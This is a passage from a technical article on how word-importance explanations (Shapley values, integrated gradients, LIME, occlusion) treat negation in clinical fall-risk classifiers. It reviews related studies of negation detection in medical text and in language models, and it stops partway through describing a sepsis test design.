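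Each classifier uses two features. R is 1 if the text contains "at risk for fall", N is 1 if it contains "not", and each is 0 otherwise. The words "considered to be" have no effect. Each classifier outputs 1 for a high risk of falling and 0 for a low risk.

Classifier A outputs R. Classifier B outputs R(1 − N), which equals 1 only when the phrase appears without "not".

| Text | R | N | Output of A | Output of B |
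|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "at risk for fall" only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "not" only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Full sentence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Classifier A wrongly flags the patient in the full sentence. The two classifiers agree on the other three texts, so a developer who tested them only on notes without negation would find them equally good.

### Scores for A and B

For classifier A, occlusion, Shapley values, integrated gradients and LIME all give R = 1 and N = 0, because "at risk for fall" raises the output from 0 to 1 with or without "not". A display of these scores would colour "at risk for fall" and leave "not" uncoloured.

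The methods give different scores for classifier B. Occlusion starts from the full sentence, for which B outputs 0. Removing "not" raises the output to 1, so N scores −1. Removing the phrase leaves the output at 0, so R scores 0.

A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output from adding it, taken over the two orders in which the features can be added to an empty text. Adding "not" first leaves the output at 0, and adding the phrase next doesn't change it. Adding the phrase first raises the output to 1, and adding "not" next returns it to 0. The Shapley value is therefore +1/2 for R and −1/2 for N.

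Integrated gradients moves both features from 0 to 1 together. When both have reached α, the gradient of R(1 − N) is 1 − α for R and −α for N, which gives:

R = ∫₀¹ (1 − α) dα = +1/2

N = ∫₀¹ (−α) dα = −1/2

The gradient for R starts at 1 and falls to 0 by the end of the path, so all of R's credit comes from points where "not" is only partly present. The plain gradient at the sentence itself is 0 for R and −1 for N, the same values occlusion gives.

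LIME fits a linear formula to the outputs for the four texts. With equal weights, a feature's coefficient is the average output of the texts that contain it minus the average output of those that lack it. For R this is 1/2 − 0, and for N it is 0 − 1/2. The fitted formula is:

g = 1/4 + R/2 − N/2

It predicts 1/4 for the full sentence, where B outputs 0, and it is also off by 1/4 on each of the other three texts. For "not" alone it predicts −1/4, although a risk cannot be negative.

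Unequal weights change the scores. If the full sentence has a weight of 1, each text with one feature a weight of w₁, and the empty text a weight of w₂, the coefficients are:

R = (1 + 1/w₁) / (1 + 2/w₁ + 1/w₂)

N = R − 1

Narrowing the kernel shrinks w₂ much faster than w₁, so R approaches 0 and N approaches −1, as in occlusion. If the two features make up the whole text, LIME's default kernel is already narrow enough for this, with w₁ about 0.5, w₂ about 0.0003 and R at 0.001. In a very long note, a copy can lack both the phrase and "not" and still closely resemble the original, so it gets much more weight than it would in a short text. With the default kernel, R is then about +0.37 and N about −0.63 if no other word has any effect. LIME could therefore leave the phrase uncoloured in a one-sentence note and colour it in a long one, with the same settings.

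| Method, applied to classifier B | "at risk for fall" | "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | −1 |
| Gradient at the sentence | 0 | −1 |
| Shapley values, empty baseline | +1/2 | −1/2 |
| Integrated gradients, empty baseline | +1/2 | −1/2 |
| LIME, equal weights | +1/2 | −1/2 |
| LIME, default kernel, sentence alone | +0.001 | −0.999 |
| LIME, default kernel, very long note | +0.37 | −0.63 |

SHAP programs often use a sample of other notes as the baseline instead of an empty text. Suppose that a fifth of those notes contain the phrase and half contain "not". If the program fills in missing features independently, R scores +0.2 and N scores −0.3. Now suppose that 90% of the notes with the phrase also contain "not", perhaps because of a template, and that the program uses this correlation when filling in missing features. R's score shrinks to +0.04 and N's to −0.06, because the phrase alone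 now makes it likely that "not" is nearby. Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting choices like these when publishing such scores.

### Is the positive score a mistake?

Classifier B never raises its output for a negated phrase, yet several standard methods give the phrase a score of +1/2. Whether this is an error depends on what the score is meant to measure.

Three papers from 2023 treat such scores as errors. They count a feature as relevant only if it belongs to some minimal set of features that fixes the prediction. In the full sentence, "not" alone fixes B's output at 0, so the phrase is irrelevant by this standard. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives an example in which an irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value, and argues that the sign of a score does not show whether a feature is relevant. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for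 some yes-or-no functions, an irrelevant feature gets a non-zero score and a relevant one gets zero. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) finds the same problem in some classifiers with only two features.

These papers argue well if the reader wants to know which words determined this prediction. A developer may instead want to know whether the phrase can ever raise the output. In classifier B it can when "not" is absent, and a score of +1/2 reflects that. A nurse is unlikely to read the colour this way, because the nurse is interpreting a single sentence that contains "not".

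The difficulty is that "not" interacts with "at risk for fall". Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, point out that "not" can apply to any concept, so it gives a model no information until the model combines it with another word. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, note that a reader cannot tell whether a word's large score comes from the word alone or from its interactions with other words.

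No other pair of scores would remove the problem. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, measure how far a set of scores misses when someone adds words to an empty input. For each possible text, the error is the gap between the true change in output and the sum of the scores for the words present. If a is the score for the phrase and b is the score for "not", the total error for classifier B is:

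|1 − a| + |b| + |a + b|

The three terms are for the phrase alone, "not" alone and the full sentence. Their total is at least 1 for any a and b, because (1 − a) − b + (a + b) = 1. The Shapley scores give the minimum total of 1, and the occlusion scores give 3.

Adding a score for the combination removes the error. Since R(1 − N) = R − RN, a score of +1 for the phrase and −1 for the phrase together with "not" gives the right output for all four texts. You et al. prove that groups of features can remove the error for any polynomial, with no more groups than the polynomial has terms. Their proof is for models that compute predictions by summing over such groups, but the arithmetic is the same for a list of scores.

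### Longer phrases

So far the phrase has counted as one feature, but most displays score single words. Suppose that classifier B outputs 1 only if "risk" and "fall" are both present and "not" is absent. The three words can be added in six orders. "Not" changes the output only if it is added last, which happens in two of the six orders, so its Shapley value is −1/3. "Fall" changes the output only if it is added after "risk" and before "not", which happens in one order, so its value is +1/6. "Risk" also gets +1/6, because it changes the output only if it is added after "fall" and before "not".

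If the classifier needs m words, each has a Shapley value of 1/[m(m + 1)], and "not" has −1/(m + 1). Integrated gradients gives the same numbers. LIME with equal weights gives 1/2ᵐ to each of the m words and −1/2ᵐ to "not". The table also shows classifier A, assuming it needs the same m words but still ignores "not".

| Words needed | A: each word (Shapley) | B: each word (Shapley) | B: "not" (Shapley) | B: each word (LIME) | B: "not" (LIME) |
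|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1/2 | −1/2 | +1/2 | −1/2 |
| 2 | +1/2 | +1/6 | −1/3 | +1/4 | −1/4 |
| 4 | +1/4 | +1/20 | −1/5 | +1/16 | −1/16 |

The credit given to each word of the phrase therefore shrinks quickly as the phrase gets longer. Under classifier B, the Shapley values for the four words of "at risk for fall" add up to only 1/5. If "unsteady" elsewhere in the note adds 0.1 to the output by itself, it ranks above every one of those words. "Not" also loses credit, but more slowly, and its Shapley value here is four times as large in magnitude as that of any word it negates. Occlusion gives −1 to "not" and 0 to each of the other words, regardless of the phrase's length.

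### Telling the two classifiers apart

The simplest way to tell A from B is by the prediction, which is 1 for A and 0 for B. The score for "not" also separates them, because it is 0 for A and negative for B under every method in the example. The score for the phrase is less useful because it is positive for A and, under most of the methods, also positive for B.

Some displays colour only the words that count towards a fall, which for both classifiers are "at risk for fall". The colour should be fainter for B, but many displays give the strongest colour to the highest score in the text. The two displays then look identical, even though only one classifier has flagged the patient.

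Many real classifiers probably fall somewhere between A and B. Consider one that outputs R(1 − cN), where c, from 0 to 1, sets how strongly it responds to "not". If c is 0.3, the output for the full sentence is 0.7, still a high risk. The Shapley values are +0.85 for the phrase and −0.15 for "not". The negative score correctly shows that the classifier responds to the negation, but the response is too weak to change the decision. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models that registered "not" internally but still often gave the wrong answer.

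In a full note, the prediction also depends on the rest of the note. A high risk score may come from mentions of sedatives and an earlier fracture, with no contribution from the negated sentence. The reader then can't tell from the prediction how the classifier handled "not" and has to rely on the word-importance scores alone.

### Limits on what the scores can reveal

Scores can identify classifier A or B only because there are just two candidates. With more candidates, different classifiers can share the same scores and the same prediction. Here are two more invented ones:

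| Text | Output of C | Output of D |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 50% | 50% |
| "at risk for fall" only | 70% | 90% |
| "not" only | 30% | 50% |
| Full sentence | 50% | 50% |

Classifier C treats the phrase as evidence for a fall and "not" as separate evidence against one, even when "not" has nothing to negate. Classifier D uses "not" only to cancel the phrase. Shapley values, integrated gradients and equally weighted LIME give +0.2 to the phrase and −0.2 to "not" for both classifiers. But deleting the phrase and keeping "not" lowers C's output to 30% and leaves D's at 50%, a difference no one could predict from the scores.

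The gap widens with longer texts, since a text of n words has n scores but 2ⁿ possible versions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proves a much more general result about methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the baseline output and the scores add up to the prediction, which is the same property as SHAP's local accuracy. A method is linear, in the paper's sense, if it treats each feature separately whenever the model is a plain sum of one-feature functions. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

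Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who wants to know how the output responds to a small change in one feature, such as whether it rises or falls. The user applies some rule to the scores, for example that a positive score means the output rises. The rule's sensitivity is the chance that it detects a behaviour when the model has it, and its specificity is the chance that it correctly reports nothing when the model does not. Both are worst-case figures over all the models the user considers possible. The theorem is:

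specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss reaches this limit, with a sensitivity and a specificity of 1/2, so no rule based only on the scores can guarantee a better result.

A model that uses only the patient's age, with a baseline of 40, shows why. A complete method must give age the entire difference between the output at the patient's age and the output at 40. Suppose two such models both predict a risk of 20% at age 40 and 60% at age 80, but at 80 the risk is still rising in one model and falling from a peak at 75 in the other. Age scores +0.4 for an 80-year-old in both models, so you can't tell from the score whether the risk is rising or falling at that age. The general proof similarly keeps the model's behaviour near the patient fixed and changes the model near the baseline until the score reaches any chosen value.

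The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously within some neighbourhood of its actual value, and that at least part of the baseline lies outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the set of possible models can combine any behaviour near the patient with a simple, piecewise linear shape elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

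To check whether the worst-case result applies to trained networks in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images, with no text. They tested whether the scores could be used to tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to a feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method beat guessing on the images.

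The theorem does not directly cover words that are either present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof would extend to features with more than a few distinct values, but R and N have only two. Embeddings vary continuously, so the theorem comes closer to covering integrated gradients as programs apply it to text. But it concerns small shifts in an embedding, while a nurse wants to know what would happen if the word were removed. For present-or-absent words, the comparison of C and D is more relevant evidence.

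The theorem concerns two properties that SHAP and integrated gradients both have, and it shows that having them does not make a method's scores informative about the model's behaviour. Sarpong and Commey instead describe it as proof that no attribution method can have a small set of reasonable properties at once.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask how much the user must already know about the model. They call an explanation informative if it makes the set of models that could have produced the prediction measurably less flexible, meaning less able to fit random labels. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, but informative if the user knows that the tree is shallow and has enough data points. The proof for deep trees relies on continuous data, in which two patients almost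 never have the same value. Two notes match on the presence or absence of most words, so the proof does not transfer directly to word features. The general principle still applies to the fall sentence, because the score for "not" is useful if the classifier must be A or B and much less useful if it could be anything.

Others blame the properties these methods are designed to have. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) argue that completeness and the rule that a feature the model never uses must score zero are too restrictive. They keep only a form of linearity and build scores from simple yes-or-no functions. In their introductory version for two features, a feature's score is the average output as the other feature varies from 0 to 1. For classifier B, this gives +1/2 to the phrase and 0 to "not". Dropping completeness this way would still colour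 the phrase and would remove the negative score on "not" that reveals the negation.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on altered inputs. This can take many runs for continuous features. In their example, detecting sensitivity to any of ten pixels more than 90% of the time takes about 20,000 runs. Testing a word takes only two, one on the note with "not" and one on the note without it.

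### Four causes of the highlight

When a display colours "at risk for fall" in the negated sentence, the colouring has four possible causes, and more than one may apply. Each cause can be tested with a different check.

| Cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier misses the negation | Delete "not" and run the classifier again | The output hardly changes |
| The method divides an interaction between words | Delete "not", then separately delete the phrase but keep "not" | The output rises without "not" but hardly changes without the phrase |
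| The display drops negative scores | Read the full list of scores | "Not" has a clearly negative score that the display left out |
| The phrase predicts falls whatever it asserts | Compare past patients whose notes contain the negated phrase with similar patients whose notes do not mention fall risk | Patients with the negated phrase fell more often |

Deleting "not" distinguishes classifier A, whose output stays at 1, from classifier B, whose output changes from 0 to 1. The sentence still reads naturally without "not". Deleting "at risk for fall" leaves the fragment "not considered to be", so it is safer to replace that phrase with one unrelated to falls, as in "not considered to be in pain".

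The second and third causes often occur together. With classifier B, Shapley values give the phrase +1/2, and a display that shows only positive scores hides the −1/2 for "not" that would cancel it. Showing both scores would help, though the reader would still have to work out that the two belong together. Occlusion would avoid the problem for classifier B, since it gives the phrase a score of 0.

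The fourth cause is that nurses may record an assessment of fall risk mainly for patients who seem frail, so even a reassuring assessment is a sign of some risk. Suppose that 2% of patients fall when nurses record nothing about fall risk, 5% when nurses record that they are not at risk, and 15% when nurses record that they are. A classifier that had learned these rates perfectly would handle the negation correctly, and the phrase should still get a positive score. Its Shapley value would be +0.08, with −0.05 for "not", assuming that "not" alone leaves the risk at 2%. Occlusion would also give the phrase a positive score, +0.03, which distinguishes this case from classifier B.

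A classifier can easily learn such a pattern if its developers don't select the evidence it uses. *Predicting Inpatient Falls Using Natural Language Processing of Nursing Records* did not emphasise any keywords or topics in advance. Many of the words that contributed to the predictions were related to known risk factors, which is reassuring, but a classifier trained this way can also use a phrase because of who writes it and when.

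Fall rates also help to interpret the result of deleting "not". If patients with the negated phrase fall as often as patients with the plain one, a classifier loses nothing by ignoring "not". If the rates are 5% and 15%, as in the example, ignoring it loses useful information. Raw rates can make the plain phrase look less important than it is, however, because staff take precautions with patients they consider at risk, and successful precautions lower the fall rate among those patients.

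Copied text and a near-certain prediction can hide the effect of "not" in these checks, as they can with occlusion and gradients. A tester should therefore delete "not" from every copy of the sentence, and also try the sentence with and without "not" in a short, otherwise unremarkable note, where the prediction is less certain and can change more.

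## Do the classifiers being explained take account of negation?

A display that colours "at risk for fall" and leaves "not" uncoloured may accurately describe a classifier that ignores "not". As of late 2026, programs trained to detect negation find almost all of it in radiology reports, and general-purpose language models come close when asked to look for it. But a classifier that predicts falls or deaths learns from what happened to each patient, so its training rewards correct handling of a negation only where that improves the prediction.

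### Classifiers that count words

The simplest text classifiers count words. A linear one computes:

score = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

Here cⱼ is the number of times word j occurs in the note, wⱼ is the weight the classifier has learned for that word, and b is a constant. The formula does not use word order, so "reports pain, denies fall" and "reports fall, denies pain" get the same score. A more complicated formula using the same counts would not help, because the counts are identical for both notes.

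Such a classifier can still get one negated sentence right. Suppose "fall" has a weight of +1, "not" has a weight of −1, and a total score above 0.5 triggers an alert. "Not considered to be at risk for fall" scores 0 and triggers no alert. But "did not sleep, at risk for fall" also scores 0, because the weight of "not" applies wherever the word appears. In a long note, most uses of "not" are unrelated to falls, so training will tend to give the word a weight close to zero.

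Developers can add counts of short phrases, which would cover "no falls" and "denies falls". In the fall sentence, however, "not" and "fall" are the first and last words of an eight-word phrase, and few training notes will contain that exact phrase.

Ignoring word order reduces accuracy less than one might expect. *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration* (van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2021) compared several classifiers on 48,745 notes from intensive care patients at an American hospital. For predicting death in hospital, a model that used weighted counts of 200 words had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.81 for BERT and 0.84 for the paper's own BERT-based model. The gap was wider for diagnoses, at 0.76 against 0.84. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy could easily accept a model that cannot represent the scope of a negation.

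### Rules for finding cues and scopes

Rule systems can represent scope because they use the positions of words. NegEx, which Chapman and colleagues published in 2001, works much like its successor ConText. It searches for listed cues in the same sentence as a medical term and marks the term as absent if it lies within a cue's scope. The deciding words are usually close to the term. *Beyond Negation Detection* reports that, in the notes from the 2010 research challenge, 95% of them were at most nine words before the term or fifteen words after it. The "not" in the fall sentence is well within that range.

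The fall detector by Patterson and colleagues shows how much else a rule system needs. After removing the parts of the note that caused false alarms, it works in five steps:

1. Split the note into sentences and search each one for any form of "fall".
2. Skip fixed exceptions such as "fell asleep" and longer words such as "fellow".
3. Skip mentions that are very uncertain ("may have fallen"), describe a near miss ("almost fell") or refer to the risk of a fall.
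4. Mark a remaining mention as negated if one of nine cues, such as "not", "without" or "denies", comes before it in the sentence.
5. Label the visit as a fall if the positive mentions outnumber the negated ones. A tie counts as no fall.

"Not considered to be at risk for fall" would not reach step 4, because it refers to a risk. The program would correctly report no fall, and it would do the same without the word "not".

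Steps 4 and 5 are crude. Under step 4, "did not lose consciousness when she fell" counts as a denied fall because "not" comes before "fell". Under step 5, a note that reports one fall and twice denies earlier ones counts as no fall. Patterson and colleagues chose the tie-breaking rule because the opposite rule produced many more false alarms than missed falls in their development notes.

The program made 15 errors in 500 test notes, ten of them false alarms. Two false alarms came from "negative for" phrases, such as "Negative for falls". According to the paper's table of errors, the cue was not in the program, but the methods section lists "negative" as one of the nine cues, so the exact cause is unclear. A third false alarm came from "unable to confirm falling", a phrase missing from the rules. The two "negative for" errors amount to about 6% of the 34 test notes in which human reviewers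 found a denied fall.

A developer can fix an error like this by adding a phrase to the list, which is an advantage over a neural network. But each addition can cause new errors. For example, if "negative" alone is a cue, step 4 also treats "X-ray negative after a fall" as a denied fall.

### Fall detectors based on BERT

Hospitals want to detect falls from text partly because billing codes miss many of them. *Performance of Natural Language Processing versus International Classification of Diseases Codes* explains that staff often code the result of a fall, such as a hip fracture, but not the fall itself. In a study of three Calgary hospitals, diagnosis codes identified only 27.9% of the patients who fell during their stay.

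That study is *BERT-Based Neural Network for Inpatient Fall Detection From Electronic Medical Records*, by Cheligeer, Wu and colleagues. BERT's representation of each word depends on the words around it, so a classifier built on it can in principle distinguish "fell" from "denies that she fell". Cheligeer and colleagues trained a medical version of BERT further on local hospital notes, then used it to detect falls in the records of 4,323 patients. Nurses who reviewed the charts identified 142 of these patients as having fallen.

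| Classifier | Falls found | Flagged cases that were falls | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on local notes, balanced threshold | 66.7% | 60.5% | 0.634 |
| BERT trained on local notes, most sensitive threshold | 97.7% | 15.6% | 0.268 |
| Decision tree on word counts | 51.2% | 22.2% | 0.310 |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 74.4% | 15.8% | 0.260 |
| Medical BERT without local training | 74.4% | 7.8% | 0.141 |
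| General BERT | 79.1% | 6.6% | 0.121 |

The two versions of BERT without local training did worse than the word-count models, which cannot represent scope, so being able to represent context does not guarantee a better classifier. The locally trained version's lead is also less certain than its best F1 suggests. Cheligeer and colleagues tried several alert thresholds for it but give only one result for each other model, and at the most sensitive threshold its F1 was close to those of the word-count models. The test data also appears to have contained only 43 falls, judging by the percentages.

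The study did not score negated sentences separately, so these figures do not show whether the classifier would treat "no falls overnight" correctly. Cheligeer and colleagues warn that mentions of falls before admission could cause false alarms. A classifier with an F1 of 0.634 makes many errors, and some could come from negation without anyone noticing.

### Current models on clinical negation

*Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* (Weng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent large test, which used 6,000 English-language radiology reports from three branches of a hospital in Taiwan. The hospital's software highlights alert words such as "fracture", "tumor" and "infarct", and sends a pager message for some of them. Nearly half of the alert words in the test reports were in statements that negated the condition or gave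 no reason to suspect it, so software that ignored context would raise about as many false alerts as true ones.

The researchers told three language models to delete such statements from each report and leave everything else unchanged. They gave each model ten worked examples, then checked which alert words remained. They also trained smaller BERT models on up to 4,200 reports that experts had labelled.

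| Model | F1 | Negations in sentences found | Negations in symbols or shorthand found |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on expert labels | 0.985 | 99.5% | 96.8% |
| Clinical BERT, trained on expert labels | 0.984 | 99.3% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Chat, ten examples | 0.974 | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4, ten examples | 0.957 | 97.4% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus, ten examples | 0.950 | 94.9% | 93.7% |

Negation can be written in words, as in "without displacement", or in symbols, as in "(–) Metastasis". Gemma 4 missed almost a fifth of the negations written in symbols, which matters because clinical notes contain so much shorthand. The task also required keeping expressions of doubt, such as "infarct cannot be excluded", in the report.

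Given these scores, negation in ordinary radiology sentences is nearly a solved problem, and newer models may do better. The comparison between the language models is less reliable, because a radiologist had refined the instructions on GPT-5.3 Chat. The test also provides little evidence about rarer forms, since it included only nine alert words in statements of irrelevant uncertainty and none negated by a prefix, as in "nontumoral".

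Earlier results varied more. *Beyond Negation Detection* compared systems on the 2010 challenge data. On absent conditions, GPT-4o scored 0.891 out of 1 and NegEx scored 0.897. After further training on the challenge data, a version of BERT trained on biomedical text scored 0.972 and a small Llama model scored 0.975. Commercial services from Microsoft and Amazon scored 0.761 and 0.788. The study comes from John Snow Labs, which sells competing software, and the researchers disguised the medical terms in the text they gave GPT-4o. The NegEx score may also be too high, because the program failed to match 616 of the 2,594 absent conditions and the score may exclude them.

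Hypothetical conditions were harder in the same comparison, with GPT-4o scoring 0.677 and the biomedical BERT 0.918. Since "at risk for fall" belongs in this category, a model that reliably recognises "denies falls" may do less well on a sentence about fall risk.

Two smaller comparisons also suggest that how well a model handles negation depends on how developers prepare it for the task. In *Optimized BERT-based NLP outperforms zero-shot methods for automated symptom detection*, which covers German emergency medicine, a BERT model with task-specific training detected negations well, while a Mistral model without such training did poorly. In *Automating clinical phenotyping using natural language processing*, a negation classifier based on a language model missed fewer disease complications than a rule-based component did.

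The weakest result comes from a small, older model tested on guidelines instead of patient notes. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* reports that GPT-4o-mini was right on only 31.6% of the questions whose correct answer was "no". One guideline stated that adding dry needling to physiotherapy "provides no added benefit" for chronic neck pain, but the model answered that it helped.

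Large models can also have trouble when the evidence is spread over a patient's whole record. Stinard tested Claude Opus 4.6 on questions about hospital patients, using software that retrieved facts from their notes. When the retrieved facts carried labels such as "absent" or "possible", the score on negation questions rose by 22.7 percentage points, but the score on questions about past conditions fell by 30. Neither figure is very reliable, because a doctor who checked a sample of the reference answers found 56% of them defective. Many of the defects came from the program that assigned the labels. It treated "history of CHF" as heart failure that had resolved, whereas doctors use the phrase for a chronic condition.

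### How small language models process "not"

Zhou and colleagues looked inside language models to find out why they get negated questions wrong. They used 648 pairs of prompts, made from 162 questions in four wordings. In one pair, the correct completion of "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" is "frog", and the correct completion of "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" is "dog".

For each prompt, they compared the logits of the two answers, which are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities:

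Δ = logit("dog") − logit("frog")

The model gets the negated prompt right if Δ is above zero. Zhou and colleagues also measured sensitivity, the share of pairs in which Δ is higher with "not" than with "indeed". A model can be sensitive to negation and still give the wrong answer. For example, if Δ is −6 with "indeed" and −1 with "not" (invented figures), the negation cuts the odds in favour of "frog" from about 400 to 1 to less than 3 to 1, but the model still answers "frog".

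They tested six open models with about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) each. The last column gives accuracy on negated prompts after they disabled part of each network.

| Model | Correct with "indeed" | Correct with "not" | Sensitivity | Correct with "not", late attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
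| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

An accuracy near 50% probably doesn't mean that a model was guessing between two answers, given the sensitivity figures. "Not" shifted the odds in the right direction in at least 95% of pairs for every model. OLMo-2's training snapshots are also evidence against guessing. Its accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply early in training and then partly recovered, which suggests that it first learned a strong preference for the un-negated answer.

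Zhou and colleagues traced much of this preference to attention in the later layers, which favoured words associated with the topic, such as "frog" after "amphibian". They disabled this attention by letting each token, from a chosen layer onward, attend only to itself and the first token of the prompt. Accuracy on negated prompts rose by 8 to 21 percentage points. Accuracy on positive prompts was already close to its normal level by the layer that worked best, so the later attention contributed little to it. About a third of the negated answers were still wrong, and the reported gain is somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the best layer for each model using the same prompts on which they measured accuracy.

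They then considered two ways in which a model might arrive at a correct answer. It might suppress words related to the negated concept, or it might construct a representation of the whole phrase, so that "not gas" promotes "solid". Experiments on Llama-3.1 and Mistral pointed to both, in this order:

1. In the first few layers, attention copies information about "not" to the position of the concept it negates. By the fourth layer, a simple linear test at that position could tell negated from positive prompts almost perfectly.
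2. In the middle layers, attention passes the combined meaning to the end of the prompt. Disabling it around layer 14 of Llama-3.1 made the answers much worse, while disabling it around layer 17 made them better.
3. Later parts of the network promote specific answers that fit. For a question about operating systems that are not open source, one component promoted "Windows".

To compare construction with suppression, Zhou and colleagues translated the output of the middle attention layers into words. They used another language model to check the ten most promoted and the ten most suppressed words at each layer. It found promoted words related to "not Y", such as "inland" for "not located near the ocean", in more than 80% of examples, and suppressed words related to Y itself in more than 30%. One related word at any of nine layers was enough to count, which is a lenient standard but the same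 for both mechanisms.

These are small open models without training to follow instructions, and the prompts test general knowledge, so the results are little evidence of how often a large current model would misread a nurse's note. They do show that a network can register the "not" and still answer wrongly. A fall classifier could likewise register the negation too weakly to change its decision.

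### What outcome classifiers learn from records

Even if a model can detect negation when asked to, a classifier trained on patient outcomes may not use it. The direct evidence on such classifiers is older and more limited. In 2021, van Aken and colleagues had doctors examine their model's predictions for 20 randomly chosen patients. Negation did not generally mislead the model, but it made isolated errors, especially with medical forms of negation. For example, it took "abstinent from alcohol" as a sign of alcohol dependence syndrome.

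For some patients, that prediction may match the diagnosis code in their record, even though it looks like a misreading of the note. Doctors are more likely to write "abstinent from alcohol" about a former heavy drinker than about someone who never drank much, and the study's diagnosis codes use the same three-digit number for current alcohol dependence and dependence in remission.

Another experiment by van Aken and colleagues shows how closely such a model can follow patterns in its data. They varied the stated age in 20 notes from 18 to over 90 and left the rest of the text unchanged. The predicted risk of death mostly rose with age, as it should, but it also peaked at certain ages for no medical reason. They traced these peaks to death rates among patients of those ages in the original data.

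A classifier could learn from documentation habits in the same way, one of the four possible causes of a misleading highlight. Patterson and colleagues note that emergency doctors often state that a patient did not fall, presumably because the injury or the patient's age made a fall seem possible. Yet only 34 of their 500 notes contained such a denial, and most of the other patients without a fall had notes that didn't mention falling. The patients with a denial may well differ from those other patients.

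The Calgary data indirectly support this. Patients who fell had a median stay of 12 days, compared with 3 days for the others, and 13.4% of them spent time in intensive care, compared with 3.4% of the others. A longer stay produces more nursing notes and routine assessments, so the words "risk for fall" would probably appear more often in the full records of patients who fell, whether or not the assessments were reassuring. But a fall can lengthen a stay, so these figures do not show that staff had assessed these patients more often before they fell.

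Cheligeer and colleagues also compared classifiers that used one day of notes with others that used the whole stay, and one day worked best. However, their classifier could process only three segments of about 400 tokens each, so it could not have used most of the notes from a long stay. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the amount of documentation was not a useful signal.

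## Do explanations recover negation when the correct answer is known?

If an explanation leaves out "not", either the classifier did not use the word or the explanation method missed it. To tell which, a tester has to determine, independently of the explanation, whether the classifier used the negation. Researchers have developed several ways to do this, but few have applied them to negation. The most direct clinical test, by Sushil and colleagues, dates from 2020.

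### Why the score for "not" is not enough

A wrong prediction does not show that the classifier ignored "not". *SyntaxShap* (2024), which introduces a grammar-aware version of SHAP, examined sentences where the language model Mistral 7B predicted a next word that did not fit the negation. Low scores were expected for "not", "no" and "without" in these sentences, but the method ranked the negation word first in more than 80% of them. The paper concludes that explanations can be faithful to a model without matching what people expect.

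Zhou and colleagues found that "not" often shifted a model's odds in the right direction without changing its answer. So the high scores in *SyntaxShap* may also be read as correctly showing that the word influenced Mistral.

A high score for "no" is also ambiguous evidence that a classifier handles negation, even when its prediction is correct. *Explaining transformer-based classification of radiology reports* applied SHAP to classifiers that detect small vessel disease and other abnormalities. "No" was among the most informative words for normal reports, which the paper presents as evidence that the models are sensitive to negation. But a classifier that only counts words could also give "no" a high score, because normal reports contain it more often.

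The sign of the score can also mislead. *ExSum* (2022) found that negation words in film reviews typically had negative scores, whether the review was favourable or not. A classifier that treats "not" as weak evidence of an unfavourable review wherever it appears would produce this pattern without linking the word to the phrase it negates.

Testers therefore need other evidence of what the classifier does. The table lists the main ways to get it.

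| Test design | Where the evidence comes from | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from a known rule | The tester writes the rule that decides every label | Whether the classifier learned that rule or a substitute |
| Known classifier | The tester builds the classifier by hand, or trains it until it makes no errors | Whether the results apply to ordinary classifiers |
| Planted shortcut | The tester adds nonsense words that decide the label, and checks that the classifier relies on them | Whether "not" works like a nonsense word |
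| Minimal pair | The tester compares the outputs for two texts that differ in one element | How to divide the credit among the other words |
| Deletion test | The tester removes the highest-scoring words and measures the change in output | Whether the change comes from lost meaning or from unnatural text |

### Sepsis documents labelled by a rule

Sushil and colleagues wrote their own labelling rule and made it depend on negation. The task was to recognise sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They built artificial documents from real sentences in MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive care records, in five steps:

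1. Collect sentences of 3 to 15 words that mention an infection, such as "meningitis", or one of six signs of inflammation, such as "tachycardia" (a fast heartbeat) or "altered mental status".
2. Assemble 50,000 documents of 17 sentences each, with one sentence about infection, one for each of the six signs, and ten that mention none of these terms.
3. Assemble another 20,000 documents entirely from sentences without the terms.
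4. Run CLAMP, a program for analysing clinical text, to find out which terms are negated.
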